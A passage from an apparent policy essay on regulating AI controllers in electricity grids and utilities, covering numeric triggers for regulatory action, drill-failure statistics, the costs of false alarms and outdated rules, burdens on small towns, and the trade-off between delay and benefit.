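1,000 − 200 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 600 MW

Faster reporting would let the regulator allow more equipment before having to act. If the figures arrived immediately, the trigger could be 700 MW.

The third trigger, three or more failures in 20 drills, has to distinguish poor preparation from bad luck. If staff at well-prepared plants fail 5% of drills, and each drill is independent, there is about an 8% chance of reaching the trigger. If staff at poorly prepared plants fail 20%, the chance is 79%. Lowering the trigger to two failures would catch 93% of poorly prepared regions but raise the false-alarm rate to 26%. The regulator therefore starts by repeating the drills, which is cheap, and takes stricter action only if the region reaches the trigger again. Only about 0.6% of well-prepared regions would reach it twice in a row, but more than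 a third of poorly prepared regions would avoid stricter action.

Companies might avoid the first trigger by calling their systems advisory. To prevent this, the regulator could count a system as autonomous if operators accept nearly all of its recommendations within a few seconds. The regulator would also need an estimate for home batteries whose owners never report which model they use.

### The costs of acting early

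False alarms waste money and damage credibility. Before 2000, governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary, partly because some countries that spent much less also had few problems. Successful preparation for AI failures could look as wasteful afterwards. Starting with inexpensive responses, such as repeating a drill or requesting data, limits the damage from a false alarm.

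Early rules can also preserve outdated designs. At the time of the 2025 blackout, Spain's procedure for controlling grid voltage dated from 2000, when wind and solar power were minor sources of electricity. Less than two months after the blackout, the regulator approved a new version that lets wind and solar plants help control the voltage. A rule on AI controllers should therefore state the result it requires, such as keeping a tank below its limit, and expire unless the regulator renews it. However, a useful protection could then lapse while its supporters are busy with something else.

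Small utilities would bear the heaviest burden for their size. A $60,000 licence application would cost about $35 for each of Braham's 1,700 residents, but six cents per resident in a city of a million. Regulators could let a vendor get a single approval for a standard controller and fallback, so that each town would have to check only its own installation. Several towns could also share a team that runs drills and takes manual control of plants. Without such help, small towns might respond to the rules by keeping old equipment or installing AI without telling anyone.

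The most serious objection is that delay can do harm too. Waymo's driverless cars appear to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an automatic switch might have prevented part of the Iberian blackout. Suppose a new grid controller would spare customers 30 million minutes of lost power a year, and a year of further testing would cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 2% to 1%. If such a failure would cause a billion minutes of lost power, the delay would prevent 10 million minutes on average but add 30 million, so the regulator should let the controller start. If the testing instead cut the risk from 5% to 1%, the delay would prevent 40 million minutes on average, and the regulator should wait.

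Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately before a technology has been in use for some time, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. A regulator can partly avoid the choice by allowing the controller on 200 MW of equipment while testing continues. Customers would get some of the benefit, and the grid could still absorb the change if the controller failed everywhere at once.
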